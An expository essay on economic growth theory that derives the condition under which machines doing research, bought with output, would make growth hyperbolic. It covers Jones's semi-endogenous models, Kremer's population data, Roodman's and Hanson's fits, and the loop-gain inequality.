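# When output can buy researchers: the condition under which automated research makes growth hyperbolic

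## Why does research keep growth steady today instead of accelerating it?

In the United States, output per person has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years (Jones, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, 2021). Since the 1990s, much of the economic theory that tries to explain such growth has focused on new ideas, such as better seeds, better chips and better ways to run a warehouse. People find these ideas, so the number of researchers limits how fast new ideas arrive.

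Artificial intelligence (AI) might allow machines to do research, and an economy can build machines out of its own output. Ideas would then raise output, the added output would be used to build more machine researchers, and those researchers would find more ideas. If that loop is strong enough, growth becomes *hyperbolic*, meaning that its rate rises without limit before a fixed date. If the loop is weaker, growth stays exponential or slower. An inequality between a few exponents separates the two cases, and nearly all of those exponents already appear in the model economists use for an economy with human researchers.

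### Ideas and output

In this theory, an idea is an instruction for arranging things, such as a chip design, a recipe or a piece of software. Economists call ideas *nonrival* because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, quotes Thomas Jefferson's 1813 description of this property, in which someone who lights a taper at his receives light without darkening him. Computers are rival, so a million workers need a million of them, but the spreadsheet program they run only has to be written once.

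Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, shows how this affects production with the example of a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. It then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, which is 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, apparently a slip for bytes.) To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling every input would have tripled the storage it produced. Production therefore has constant returns to scale in factories and workers alone, but increasing returns when ideas are included as an input.

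The standard production function builds this in:

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is the labour that makes goods. A 1% rise in capital raises output by α%, a 1% rise in labour raises it by (1−α)%, and a 1% rise in ideas raises it by σ%. Capital earns about a third of income, so α is about one third. Since α and 1−α add up to 1, doubling the machines and the workers doubles output, as with the second disk factory. Doubling the ideas as well multiplies output by 2^(1+σ), or four if σ is 1. σ is 1 when ideas raise the productivity of all inputs equally. Some papers instead set σ equal to 1−α, which treats better ideas like extra labour.

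Capital has its own equation:

dK/dt = s × Y − w × K

Each year the economy turns a share s of its output into new machines and loses a fraction w of the old ones to wear. Capital is therefore an *accumulable* factor, an input that people can increase by spending output on it, but the human population today is not.

Accumulating capital alone does not keep growth going. If α is one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, while the yearly loss to wear doubles, and at some point all saving goes into replacements. But capital does amplify the effect of better ideas, because part of the extra output they produce becomes machines, which raise output again. Dividing both sides of the production function by Y^α and rearranging shows that, once the ratio of capital to output has settled, output per worker is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). With σ at 1 and α at one third, 1% more ideas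 eventually raises output per worker by 1.5%.

### The idea production function

Ideas need an equation too, and most of what follows depends on this one:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. R is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ, the research elasticity, is the percentage by which new ideas increase when research effort rises by 1%. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, λ would be 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more new ideas a year.

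The exponent φ, the returns to the knowledge stock, describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Jones treats it as the net result of two opposite effects. Earlier discoveries help later researchers, so someone who has calculus or a microscope finds more in a year than someone without. But researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, which leaves the hard ones for later. φ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is.

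What matters for growth is the percentage increase in ideas, so it helps to divide the equation by A. Writing g_A for the growth rate of ideas:

g_A = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

The exponent in the denominator, 1−φ, measures how fast ideas get harder to find, in that proportional improvements get harder to make. It can be positive even when old ideas help a lot in finding new ones. If φ = 0.5, for example, an economy with four times as many ideas finds twice as many new ones each year with the same researchers, but its stock of ideas grows half as fast in percentage terms. For any φ below 1, old ideas don't help enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant without more researchers.

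(Economists write this quantity in several ways. Jones in 2021 uses β for 1−φ, and so do Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. But in Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a short paper on the same family of models, β links the number of products in an economy to its population. A value of β means nothing until one has checked which paper it comes from.)

### Why the growth rate settles down

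Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g_R. The numerator of the last equation then grows at λ × g_R and the denominator at (1−φ) × g_A. The growth rate of ideas stays constant only if the two match, which gives

g_A = [λ/(1−φ)] × g_R = r × g_R

The ratio r = λ/(1−φ), called the *returns to research*, is the long-run percentage growth in ideas for each 1% of growth in research effort. Jones published the result in 1995 in "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth". It is the core of *semi-endogenous growth* theory, in which people create growth by doing research, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

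The economy also moves towards this rate from either side. If ideas are growing faster than r × g_R, the denominator outruns the numerator and growth slows; if they are growing more slowly, growth picks up. In symbols,

dg_A/dt = g_A × [λ × g_R − (1−φ) × g_A]

The number of researchers keeps growing, which would raise the growth rate if each proportional improvement weren't also getting harder to find. These two effects cancel, so growth stays steady.

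Romer's model is the special case φ = 1, in which a fixed number of researchers sustains constant growth forever and a growing number keeps raising the growth rate. The 1995 paper departs from that case because data from industrial economies contradict the prediction that a larger research effort brings faster growth, according to its abstract, reproduced in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. The number of researchers rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up.

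A one-time increase in research makes an economy richer without making it grow faster in the long run. If a country doubled its researchers overnight and λ were 1, idea growth would double that day and then gradually fall back to its earlier rate. How quickly it falls depends heavily on 1−φ. Jones calculates that an economy with 1−φ = 3, pushed from its long-run rate of 1% up to 2%, loses half of the excess in about 14 years. With 1−φ = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, it takes about 200 years. An economy can therefore stay above its long-run rate for a very long time, and a few decades of data may not be enough to distinguish temporary growth from long-run growth.

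The equations also describe the world as a whole better than they describe any one country. Singapore grows partly through ideas discovered elsewhere, so R should count researchers everywhere whose findings spread.

### Two worked examples

The estimate for the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) implies that r is 0.32. With λ set to 1, 1−φ is then about 3.1, so after the stock of ideas doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many researchers.

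In the first example, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, so ideas grow by 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year. Just to keep ideas growing at that rate, the number of researchers must double about every 17 years and be more than seven times as large after 50 years.

The second example starts from the same 1.3% but freezes the research force. Setting g_R to zero in the equation for dg_A/dt and solving it gives

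g(t) = g0 / (1 + (1−φ) × g0 × t)

With g0 = 0.013 and t = 50, the denominator is 1 + 3.1 × 0.013 × 50, or about 3.0, so growth has fallen from 1.3% to about 0.4% a year. Growth halves in the first 25 years and is below 0.3% after a century. The stock of ideas still increases every year and has no ceiling, but it rises by 43% over the first 50 years, compared with 92% if growth had stayed at 1.3%.

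The American record lies between the two examples. In a rough accounting of growth since the 1950s, Jones attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2% annual rise in output per person to productivity. Of that, 0.3 points come from a better use of people and resources (for instance, fewer barriers keeping women and Black Americans out of skilled jobs), 0.7 from a rising share of the population in research, and only 0.3 from population growth. Most of the remaining growth in output per person comes from longer schooling. The split relies on an assumed exponent of one third and a tentative figure for the better use of resources, so the exact decimals are unreliable. The broader pattern is more robust. Most of what has kept US growth steady is a set of one-off gains spread over decades, because the share of people in research cannot pass 100% and years of schooling cannot rise forever. In the long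 run, population growth is the only one of these sources left.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Everyday language uses "exponential" for anything fast. In growth theory the word has an exact meaning, and three patterns need keeping apart.

Growth is *exponential* when its percentage rate is constant. It is *double-exponential* when that rate rises by a constant percentage each year. A double-exponential economy eventually overtakes any exponential one, but its output is finite at every date. Growth is *hyperbolic* when a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate because it is larger. In the simplest version, the rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite number of years, at the end of which the equation gives infinite output.

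Each pattern in the table starts at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year. The first column again holds the research force fixed, with 1−φ = 3.1. In the double-exponential column, the growth rate rises by 2% of itself each year, and in the hyperbolic column it equals 2% times the level. Growth rates at each date are in brackets.

| Year | Frozen research force | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
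| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.4 (0.8%) | 1.6 (2%) | 1.9 (3.3%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 40 | 1.5 (0.6%) | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5.0 (10%) |
| 49 | 1.6 (0.5%) | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 1.6 (0.5%) | 2.7 (2%) | 5.6 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 1.9 (0.3%) | 7.4 (2%) | 595 (14.8%) | no value |

For the first 25 years the last two columns are hard to tell apart, and noisy data might make it impossible. Year 50 in the hyperbolic column is a *finite-time singularity*, the date at which the model's quantities become infinite. No real economy produces an infinite amount of anything, so a singularity means the model stops applying at some earlier date. Aghion, Jones and Jones observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that discussions of AI often use the word more loosely, for unbounded growth in machine intelligence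 or in output.

### The missing link

In the model with human researchers, researchers produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output produces machines, which raise output further. The chain stops there because output does not produce people.

Output can do a few things that resemble buying researchers, but each has a limit. Higher spending can move people from factories into laboratories, but only until everyone suitable is there. It can also pay for education. Jones considers a case in which each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of schooling produce a much better researcher, but the next generation also starts from nothing and stops after 20 years, so the quality of researchers rises once and then stays constant. Output also buys laboratory equipment, which Jones leaves out of the idea equation to keep the model simple. Equipment makes researchers more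 productive, but people still have to do the part of the work that it cannot.

In the model, population grows in proportion to its size, so the number of researchers grows exponentially. The growth rate is set outside the model and does not rise with output. A feedback loop would need higher output to lead to more people, but in rich countries today the relation runs the other way. Women there have fewer than two children on average, as Jones notes, which is too few to keep a population constant. Trammell and Korinek likewise point out that, of the two inputs to production, capital accumulates with output but labour does not.

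## Has output ever paid for more researchers before?

For most of history, higher output probably did lead to more researchers, because it fed more people. A better plough or a new crop increased the population, and some of the additional people had ideas that increased the food supply again. If families raised as many children as the harvest could support, the effect on growth was the same as that of a research budget that rises with output. The centuries before about 1900 are therefore the closest thing to a historical test of this feedback loop.

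### Kremer's model of a world at subsistence

The standard version comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Output depends on ideas, people and land:

Y = A × P^(1−θ) × T^θ

P is the population, T is land and θ is the exponent on land. The amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Output per person is then A / P^θ, which falls as more people share the same land.

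Kremer adds the economist Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below, until income returns to that level. Better technology then raises population but not long-run income per person. If A / P^θ stays constant, a 1% improvement in technology raises population by (1/θ)%. Kremer considers one third a generous value for θ, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop. At that value, 1% better technology supports 3% more people.

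For ideas, the simplest version of the model treats everyone as a potential inventor with the same chance of success however many others there are. It also sets λ and φ to 1, so ideas grow at the rate δ × P. Population grows 1/θ times as fast as ideas, which gives

g_P = (δ/θ) × P

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so a world with twice as many people has twice the growth rate, as in the hyperbolic column of the earlier table.

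Hyperbolic growth does not require φ to be 1. With the general idea production function, g_P is proportional to P^(λ − θ(1−φ)), so g_P rises with population as long as r is greater than θ. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, for example, the exponent is two thirds, and growth still accelerates, but less steeply than when φ is 1. The condition for machines has the same form, with purchasable capital in place of people.

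### Population counts and rising seas

Kremer compiled 38 estimates of world population, from 125,000 in 1 million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year in the 190,000 years before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. Across the series, each additional billion people goes with growth about half a percentage point higher, and the fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. When Kremer estimates the exponent on population rather than fixing it, his main estimate is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Other weightings and end dates give values between 0.91 and 1.43.

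Something else that rose over time could have produced the same pattern, so Kremer also compares regions that had no contact. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted and the sea covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If ideas come from people, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster.

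By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by Australia, where people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and the means of making fire. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer also calculated the population densities his model would produce if every region had started at the same density and the Old World had ended at its actual density.

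| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer argues that if population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would have only a one in 24 chance of ranking in order of size. That calculation treats the regions as alike in everything but size. A large landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking whatever the number of inventors. The model also predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' recorded density. I think the comparison does support the theory, but four or five regions are too few to be strong evidence.

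### Why more income stopped meaning more people

Kremer's fuller model also explains how the loop ended. As population rises, ideas arrive faster, and population has to grow ever faster to hold income at subsistence. But people can only have children so fast. Once technology improves too quickly for population growth to keep up, income per person starts to rise.

A rise in income increases population growth when incomes are low but reduces it when they are higher. The reduction probably occurs because higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, and because parents spend more on educating each child. This change is called the *demographic transition*. World population growth peaked in the 1960s in Kremer's data, and the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

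Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turns this history into a general claim about accumulable factors. For 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology all increased when output did. Doubling all three more than doubles output, so growth accelerated. Around 1880, higher output stopped leading to more people. Capital and technology were still accumulable, but the returns to those two alone were not increasing, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. ("Returns" here has to cover the whole loop, including how hard new ideas are to find. In the production of goods alone, the exponents on ideas and capital still add up to more than 1.)

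The same theory can therefore explain both why growth accelerated before 1880 and why it hasn't since, as Davidson also argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, more output would again lead to more research, and Davidson expects by default that growth would accelerate again. But he calls growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and also finds stagnation highly plausible.

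The theory is attractive because it explains two long stretches of history with one change, but the dates fit only loosely. World population growth kept rising for about 80 years after 1880, because the transition reached poorer countries later. Davidson's date works if the population that mattered was that of the countries doing most of the research.

### A hyperbola fitted to 12,000 years of output

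People have been fitting hyperbolic curves to history since at least 1960. That year, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

The most careful attempt is by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. It uses gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, and a growth equation that is roughly

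g_Y = c × Y^B + d + random shocks

Here c and d are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential on average if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. The shocks affect later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole path by centuries.

For data since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Projected forward from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047. Scaling the ancient figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty moves that date only to 2043 or 2050.

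The model has no demographic transition, so it can treat the modern slowdown only as a run of bad luck. Nineteenth-century growth is surprisingly high relative to the model's predictions, and from 1960 onwards growth falls lower and lower in the predicted range. With data up to 2000, the median explosion date is 2031. Another 19 years of data postpone it by 16 years, to 2047. This is what one would expect if the loop had broken and the equation had left out the break, so I wouldn't use 2047 as a forecast.

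The same equation does worse on other series. When it is fitted to world population, the median explosion comes in 2175. When it is fitted to income per person in France, a proxy for the most advanced economies, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

Roodman accepts that the model leaves a lot out, but argues that steady growth is harder to explain. In models of this kind, steady growth essentially never happens if every input responds to output. It appears only when the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. Population is the natural candidate for that input, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant. Jones reasonably answers that a rising share of people in research and longer schooling made up the difference, but this makes two centuries of steady growth look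 partly like a coincidence.

### Guesses and growth phases

Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* describes the atlas's numbers for years before 1500 as little more than guesses for most countries. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

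Errors of this size can erase the trend. In Kremer's table, population grows by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by about 0.061% a year from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher than the table gives, the two rates would become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth would have slowed.

Kremer defends his result by arguing that random errors should work against it. An undercount makes population look too low and its later growth too high, which creates a false link between small populations and fast growth. That holds for random errors, but not necessarily for historians' guesses based on a theory of population growth. Kremer thinks that McEvedy and Jones leaned, if anything, towards a theory of sudden jumps followed by plateaus, which would also work against his result. Still, when Garfinkel fitted population data up to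 1700, his interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth.

The main alternative to the hyperbola is a series of exponential phases. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits three such phases to world output over two million years. Output doubles every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. The transition from farming to industry is very gradual. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola.

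That comparison makes the phase model look better than it should, because the model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Its industrial phase also seems too fast, since world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Hanson's early data are no better than anyone else's. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he calls the record for foragers and early farmers pretty poor.

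Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that if the ancient data are worthless, they count against neither theory. He added that the better data since 1500 show clear acceleration, and that a single noisy curve needs fewer assumptions than several growth phases. Garfinkel replied that a one-off transition from farming to industry, spread over a few centuries, would look much the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised Old World populations after 1500, which was not a typical instance of the feedback loop. Garfinkel ended up considering the two theories about equally plausible.

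Roodman's reply to Garfinkel points out that much of the critique tests whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), but any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Roodman also finds separate phases quite plausible, but notes that they give little reason to expect steady growth. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, Hanson's model has output doubling every one to three weeks at some point within about a century. With an endless series of such transitions, output would become infinite in finite time, although Hanson calls this unreasonable to expect.

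I think the data can't settle this. Growth is far faster now than it was a thousand years ago, which rules out any theory of constant growth. But we know almost nothing about whether it rose smoothly with population over the previous 10,000 years.

### From farmers to machines

Even perfect population data would leave the returns to research uncertain, because Kremer's exponent combines λ, φ and θ, and many sets of values fit equally well. To separate them, he adds modern growth rates of 2% for technology and 1% for population and gets λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, which makes r equal to 2. Bloom and colleagues estimate r at 0.32. Much of the gap arises because Kremer compares ideas with the whole population, while Bloom and colleagues count researchers, whose number has grown much faster.

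Roodman's figures have a similar gap. His long-run fit implies that 1−φ is about 0.8, while US data for 1930–2015 give 4.0 when he measures research by the output spent on it. The older record is much more favorable to the loop, but machines would be taking over laboratory research, which is closer to what the US data measure.

Garfinkel warns that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. In the numbers above, an r of 0.32 is just below θ when land's exponent is one third, but well above it when the exponent is 0.1, the value Kremer tries once capital is in the model. Garfinkel also suspects that the model overstates the role of invention, since much early growth came from clearing new land and from crops and animals spreading to new places. If so, part of the acceleration that the model attributes to more inventors had other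 causes.

Machines that can do only some of the research would leave the rest undone, whereas a new person could eventually do any job that farming or inventing required. But a child takes perhaps 20 years to become useful to research, and world population has never grown much faster than 2% a year. Factories can increase the number of machines much faster than that, so the limit on births that ended Kremer's loop would not apply to them.

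## What changes when output can buy researchers?

Rich economies already spend part of their output on research, and their budgets for it grow with output. But the larger budgets buy hardly any additional researchers, because researchers' wages also rise with output.

Suppose an economy spends a share m of its output on research, and all of the money pays salaries. The number of researchers is then

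R = m × Y / wage

Labour earns a fairly constant share of income, so wages rise in proportion to output per person. If the wage is c × Y/L, with c a constant, then R = (m/c) × L, which doesn't depend on output. When output per person doubles, the research budget doubles, but so do salaries, and the economy employs as many researchers as before. Only a larger population or a larger share of output for research can raise the number of researchers.

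The share of people who do research has a ceiling, and even a huge increase in it would have a limited effect. Trammell and Korinek cite a figure of about 10 million researchers worldwide. If one person in ten did research, there would be about 80 times as many. If r is 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the world would eventually have about four times as many ideas as it would otherwise have had (80^0.32 ≈ 4). By then the growth rate would have returned to its old value, and the share could not rise 80-fold again.

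A shortage of trained people also limits what sudden increases in spending can achieve. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research and development spending goes to salaries, and that the supply of research workers responds little to pay. In US survey data, government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose work is tied to defence. Estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high if they ignore these raises. Firms that receive no federal money must also pay the higher wages, so public research crowds out some private research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, suspects that government programmes to speed up technical progress did little good because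 they neglected the supply of scientists and engineers.

Higher pay can draw more students into science, so the supply of researchers is probably less rigid over a few decades than it looks after a sudden rise in spending. But those students still come from a population that doesn't grow with output.

A machine that does research also has a price, but that price doesn't rise as the economy gets richer. A server takes a certain amount of output to build, so an economy with twice the output can build twice as many servers. With a fixed price p in place of the wage, R = m × Y/p. Output now stays in the equation, so new ideas raise output and the added output buys more research.

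### Deriving the condition

Let machines do some or all of the research, and hold the human population constant, including the researchers in it. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ × K^ξ × A^φ

K is the economy's capital. A fixed share of it works in research, and the constant δ absorbs that share along with any human researchers. The exponent ξ is the percentage by which new ideas increase when capital rises by 1%. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. If they do half of the tasks and people do the other half, ξ is λ/2, because doubling the machines then raises research effort by only 41%. (This assumes that plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. If it can't, the human tasks hold everything else back.)

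Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g_A = δ × K^ξ / A^(1−φ)

To find out whether this rate rises or falls, one has to know how much capital the economy has at each level of ideas. On a steady path, capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to Y. Leaving out constants and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", the production function from the first section then gives

K ∝ A^σ × K^α

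Dividing both sides by K^α leaves K^(1−α) ∝ A^σ, and therefore

K ∝ A^(σ/(1−α))

This expression can replace K in the equation for the growth rate of ideas:

g_A ∝ A^(σξ/(1−α)) / A^(1−φ)

Both the numerator and the denominator rise as ideas accumulate. The numerator rises because a richer economy has more machines doing research, and the denominator because each proportional improvement is harder to find. Growth accelerates if the exponent in the numerator is larger, so that σξ/(1−α) > 1−φ. Dividing both sides by 1−φ gives the central inequality:

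Γ = [σ/(1−α)] × [ξ/(1−φ)] > 1

Aghion and colleagues stated the condition in this form. If ideas raise the productivity of all inputs equally (σ = 1) and machines do all the research (ξ = λ), it becomes

φ + λ/(1−α) > 1

Capital grows in line with output when growth is steady, but in an accelerating economy the stock of machines lags behind. Aghion and colleagues therefore use the substitution to rule out steady growth. Suppose that growth were steady and Γ were above 1. Capital would be proportional to output, so the substitution would be valid and the growth rate of ideas would rise with every new idea, which contradicts steady growth. Proving that the quantities become infinite at a finite date takes more work, but the threshold is the same.

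The equation for the change in the growth rate shows how little separates this economy from one with human researchers. With people doing research, it was

dg_A/dt = g_A × [λ × g_R − (1−φ) × g_A]

and the growth of research effort, g_R, came from population. Now ξ × g_K takes the place of λ × g_R, and capital grows σ/(1−α) times as fast as ideas. Substituting both, again with capital in line with output, gives

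dg_A/dt = (1−φ) × (Γ − 1) × g_A²

The growth rate falls if Γ is below 1, stays constant if Γ is exactly 1, and rises if Γ is above 1.

A loop that is too weak for hyperbolic growth can still slow the decline in growth. In the earlier example with a frozen research force, the growth of ideas fell from 1.3% to about 0.4% a year over 50 years. If machines did all the research, with r still at 0.32 and α at one third, Γ would be 0.48 and growth would fall from 1.3% to about 0.6% over the same period. This calculation leaves out a potentially large initial burst of growth while the economy builds its machine researchers.

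### One trip around the loop

*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026), a note that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote in answer to Jones's questions, calls Γ the *loop gain*. The term comes from engineering, where it means how much a signal grows or shrinks on one trip around a feedback loop.

When ideas rise by 1%, capital eventually rises by σ/(1−α) percent. This factor is larger when α is larger, because each new machine then adds more to the output available for building further machines. With σ at 1, the factor is 1.5 if α is one third, 2 if α is one half and 10 if α is 0.9.

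The factor ξ/(1−φ) measures how strongly research capital feeds back into ideas. If research capital is permanently 1% higher, the stock of ideas will eventually be ξ/(1−φ)% higher than it would have been.

Suppose α and ξ/(1−φ) are both one third, so that Γ is 0.5. A lucky discovery that adds 1% to the stock of ideas leads to 1.5% more machines, which lead to another 0.5% of ideas, then 0.25%, and so on. The total gain in ideas approaches 2%, so the loop doubles the effect of the discovery before dying out. If ξ/(1−φ) is 0.8 instead, Γ is 1.2. The same discovery then leads to another 1.2% of ideas, then 1.44%, and the tenth increment is about six times the original 1%.

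The loop gain Γ does not depend on the saving rate, the share of capital in research, or the price of a machine, so an economy that saves 10% of its output has the same Γ as one that saves 40%. These three quantities affect how quickly growth accelerates, but not whether it does. (If machines become cheaper as ideas accumulate, as computer chips have, the loop has an additional link and Γ changes.) Jones's note makes a similar point about wear. Machines wear out in proportion to their number, while investment rises more than proportionally once Γ exceeds 1, so wear can delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

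The condition also doesn't require machines to do every task. Aghion and colleagues interpret α as the share of tasks in goods production that machines perform, and ξ as the corresponding share in research. If α, ξ and φ are all one half, Γ equals 2σ, so growth is hyperbolic for any σ above one half. This result depends heavily on the form of the production function. When the scarcer input limits output in both production and research, Aghion and colleagues get a singularity only if machines can do every task.

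*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls the link through output an economic feedback loop and combines it with a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Growth becomes hyperbolic in the model if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the economic loop may not need to exceed the threshold alone.

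### Why the term 1/(1−α) sometimes disappears

Some papers have no factor of 1/(1−α) in their condition. The usual reason is a different definition of A. Suppose ideas act like additional labour, with B standing for labour's productivity:

Y = K^α × (B × L)^(1−α)

The exponent on B is 1−α, so σ = 1−α. Then σ/(1−α) equals 1, and the condition for fully automated research reduces to λ > 1−φ. Capital no longer seems to amplify anything.

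The definition of B already includes the amplification. With α at one third, B must rise 1.5% to increase output as much as a 1% rise in A, which multiplies all inputs. A given discovery therefore counts as a larger percentage improvement in B than in A. Ideas also seem to get harder to find more slowly when progress is measured by B, because 1−φ for B is only (1−α) times its value for A.

For example, if λ = 1, α = 1/3 and 1−φ = 1.2 when A multiplies all inputs, the returns to research, r, are 1/1.2, or 0.83, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a Γ of 1.25. In terms of B, 1−φ is 0.8, r is 1.25 and the factor multiplying r is 1 instead of 1.5, so Γ is again 1.25. Someone who compared the 0.83 from the first calculation with the threshold of 1 from the second would wrongly conclude that growth can't be hyperbolic.

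This mistake is easy to make with published estimates. Trammell and Korinek apply Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about one third to an economy in which ideas multiply labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply the same estimate to an economy in which ideas multiply all inputs. An r of 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's units corresponds to 0.48 in Trammell and Korinek's. The difference doesn't change the conclusion here, since both numbers are well below 1, but it could if returns to research were higher.

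### A stock of machines or a yearly budget

So far research has used a stock of machines, such as the computers in a laboratory's own building. Many research costs are instead a yearly flow. A laboratory buys electricity and chemicals out of this year's budget, and a company that rents its computers pays for them out of this year's income. Research effort then depends on Y rather than K, and the growth rate of ideas becomes

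g_A ∝ Y^ξ / A^(1−φ)

Since output and capital are proportional on a steady path, Y is also proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)). The substitution gives the same exponents as before and therefore the same inequality. The two versions differ only once growth accelerates. A new idea raises output at once, but a stock of machines takes time to build, so growth rises more steeply when research runs on a yearly budget. (A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips that never grows is a different case, because its research effort can rise only if the software or the chips improve.)

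Erdil and Besiroglu use the yearly budget. In their model, output is A multiplied by a function of the inputs that money can buy, and a 1% increase in all of those inputs raises output by d%. They find that growth is hyperbolic if

r + d > 1

(Their φ is 1−φ here.) If capital is the only input that money can buy, d equals α. The condition r + α > 1 then rearranges to λ/(1−α) > 1−φ, the inequality for a stock of machines.

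Their derivation doesn't assume that capital stays in line with output. Output grows because research adds ideas and because investment adds machines. Research contributes a lot when output is large relative to the stock of ideas, since the budget is big and the ideas are still fairly easy to find. Investment contributes a lot when ideas are plentiful, since each machine is then very productive. A low stock of ideas therefore weakens one contribution but strengthens the other, and a standard inequality between averages puts a floor under their sum that depends on output alone:

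g_Y ≥ constant × Y^[(r + d − 1)/(1/(1−φ) + d)]

The denominator of the exponent is always positive, so the floor rises with output whenever r + d exceeds 1.

### How much of production can machines do?

The result depends heavily on the value of d, or α, which in turn depends on what machines can do outside the laboratory. The table assumes that machines do all the research and that ideas multiply all inputs.

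| Production of goods | Extra capital from 1% more ideas | Condition for hyperbolic growth | Required r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited by labour | 1% | λ > 1−φ | above 1 |
| Machines and labour, α = 1/3 | 1.5% | λ/(1−α) > 1−φ | above 0.67 |
| Machines do all the work, land has a 5% share | 20% | λ/0.05 > 1−φ | above 0.05 |
| Machines do all the work, no fixed factor | no limit | any positive λ | above 0 |

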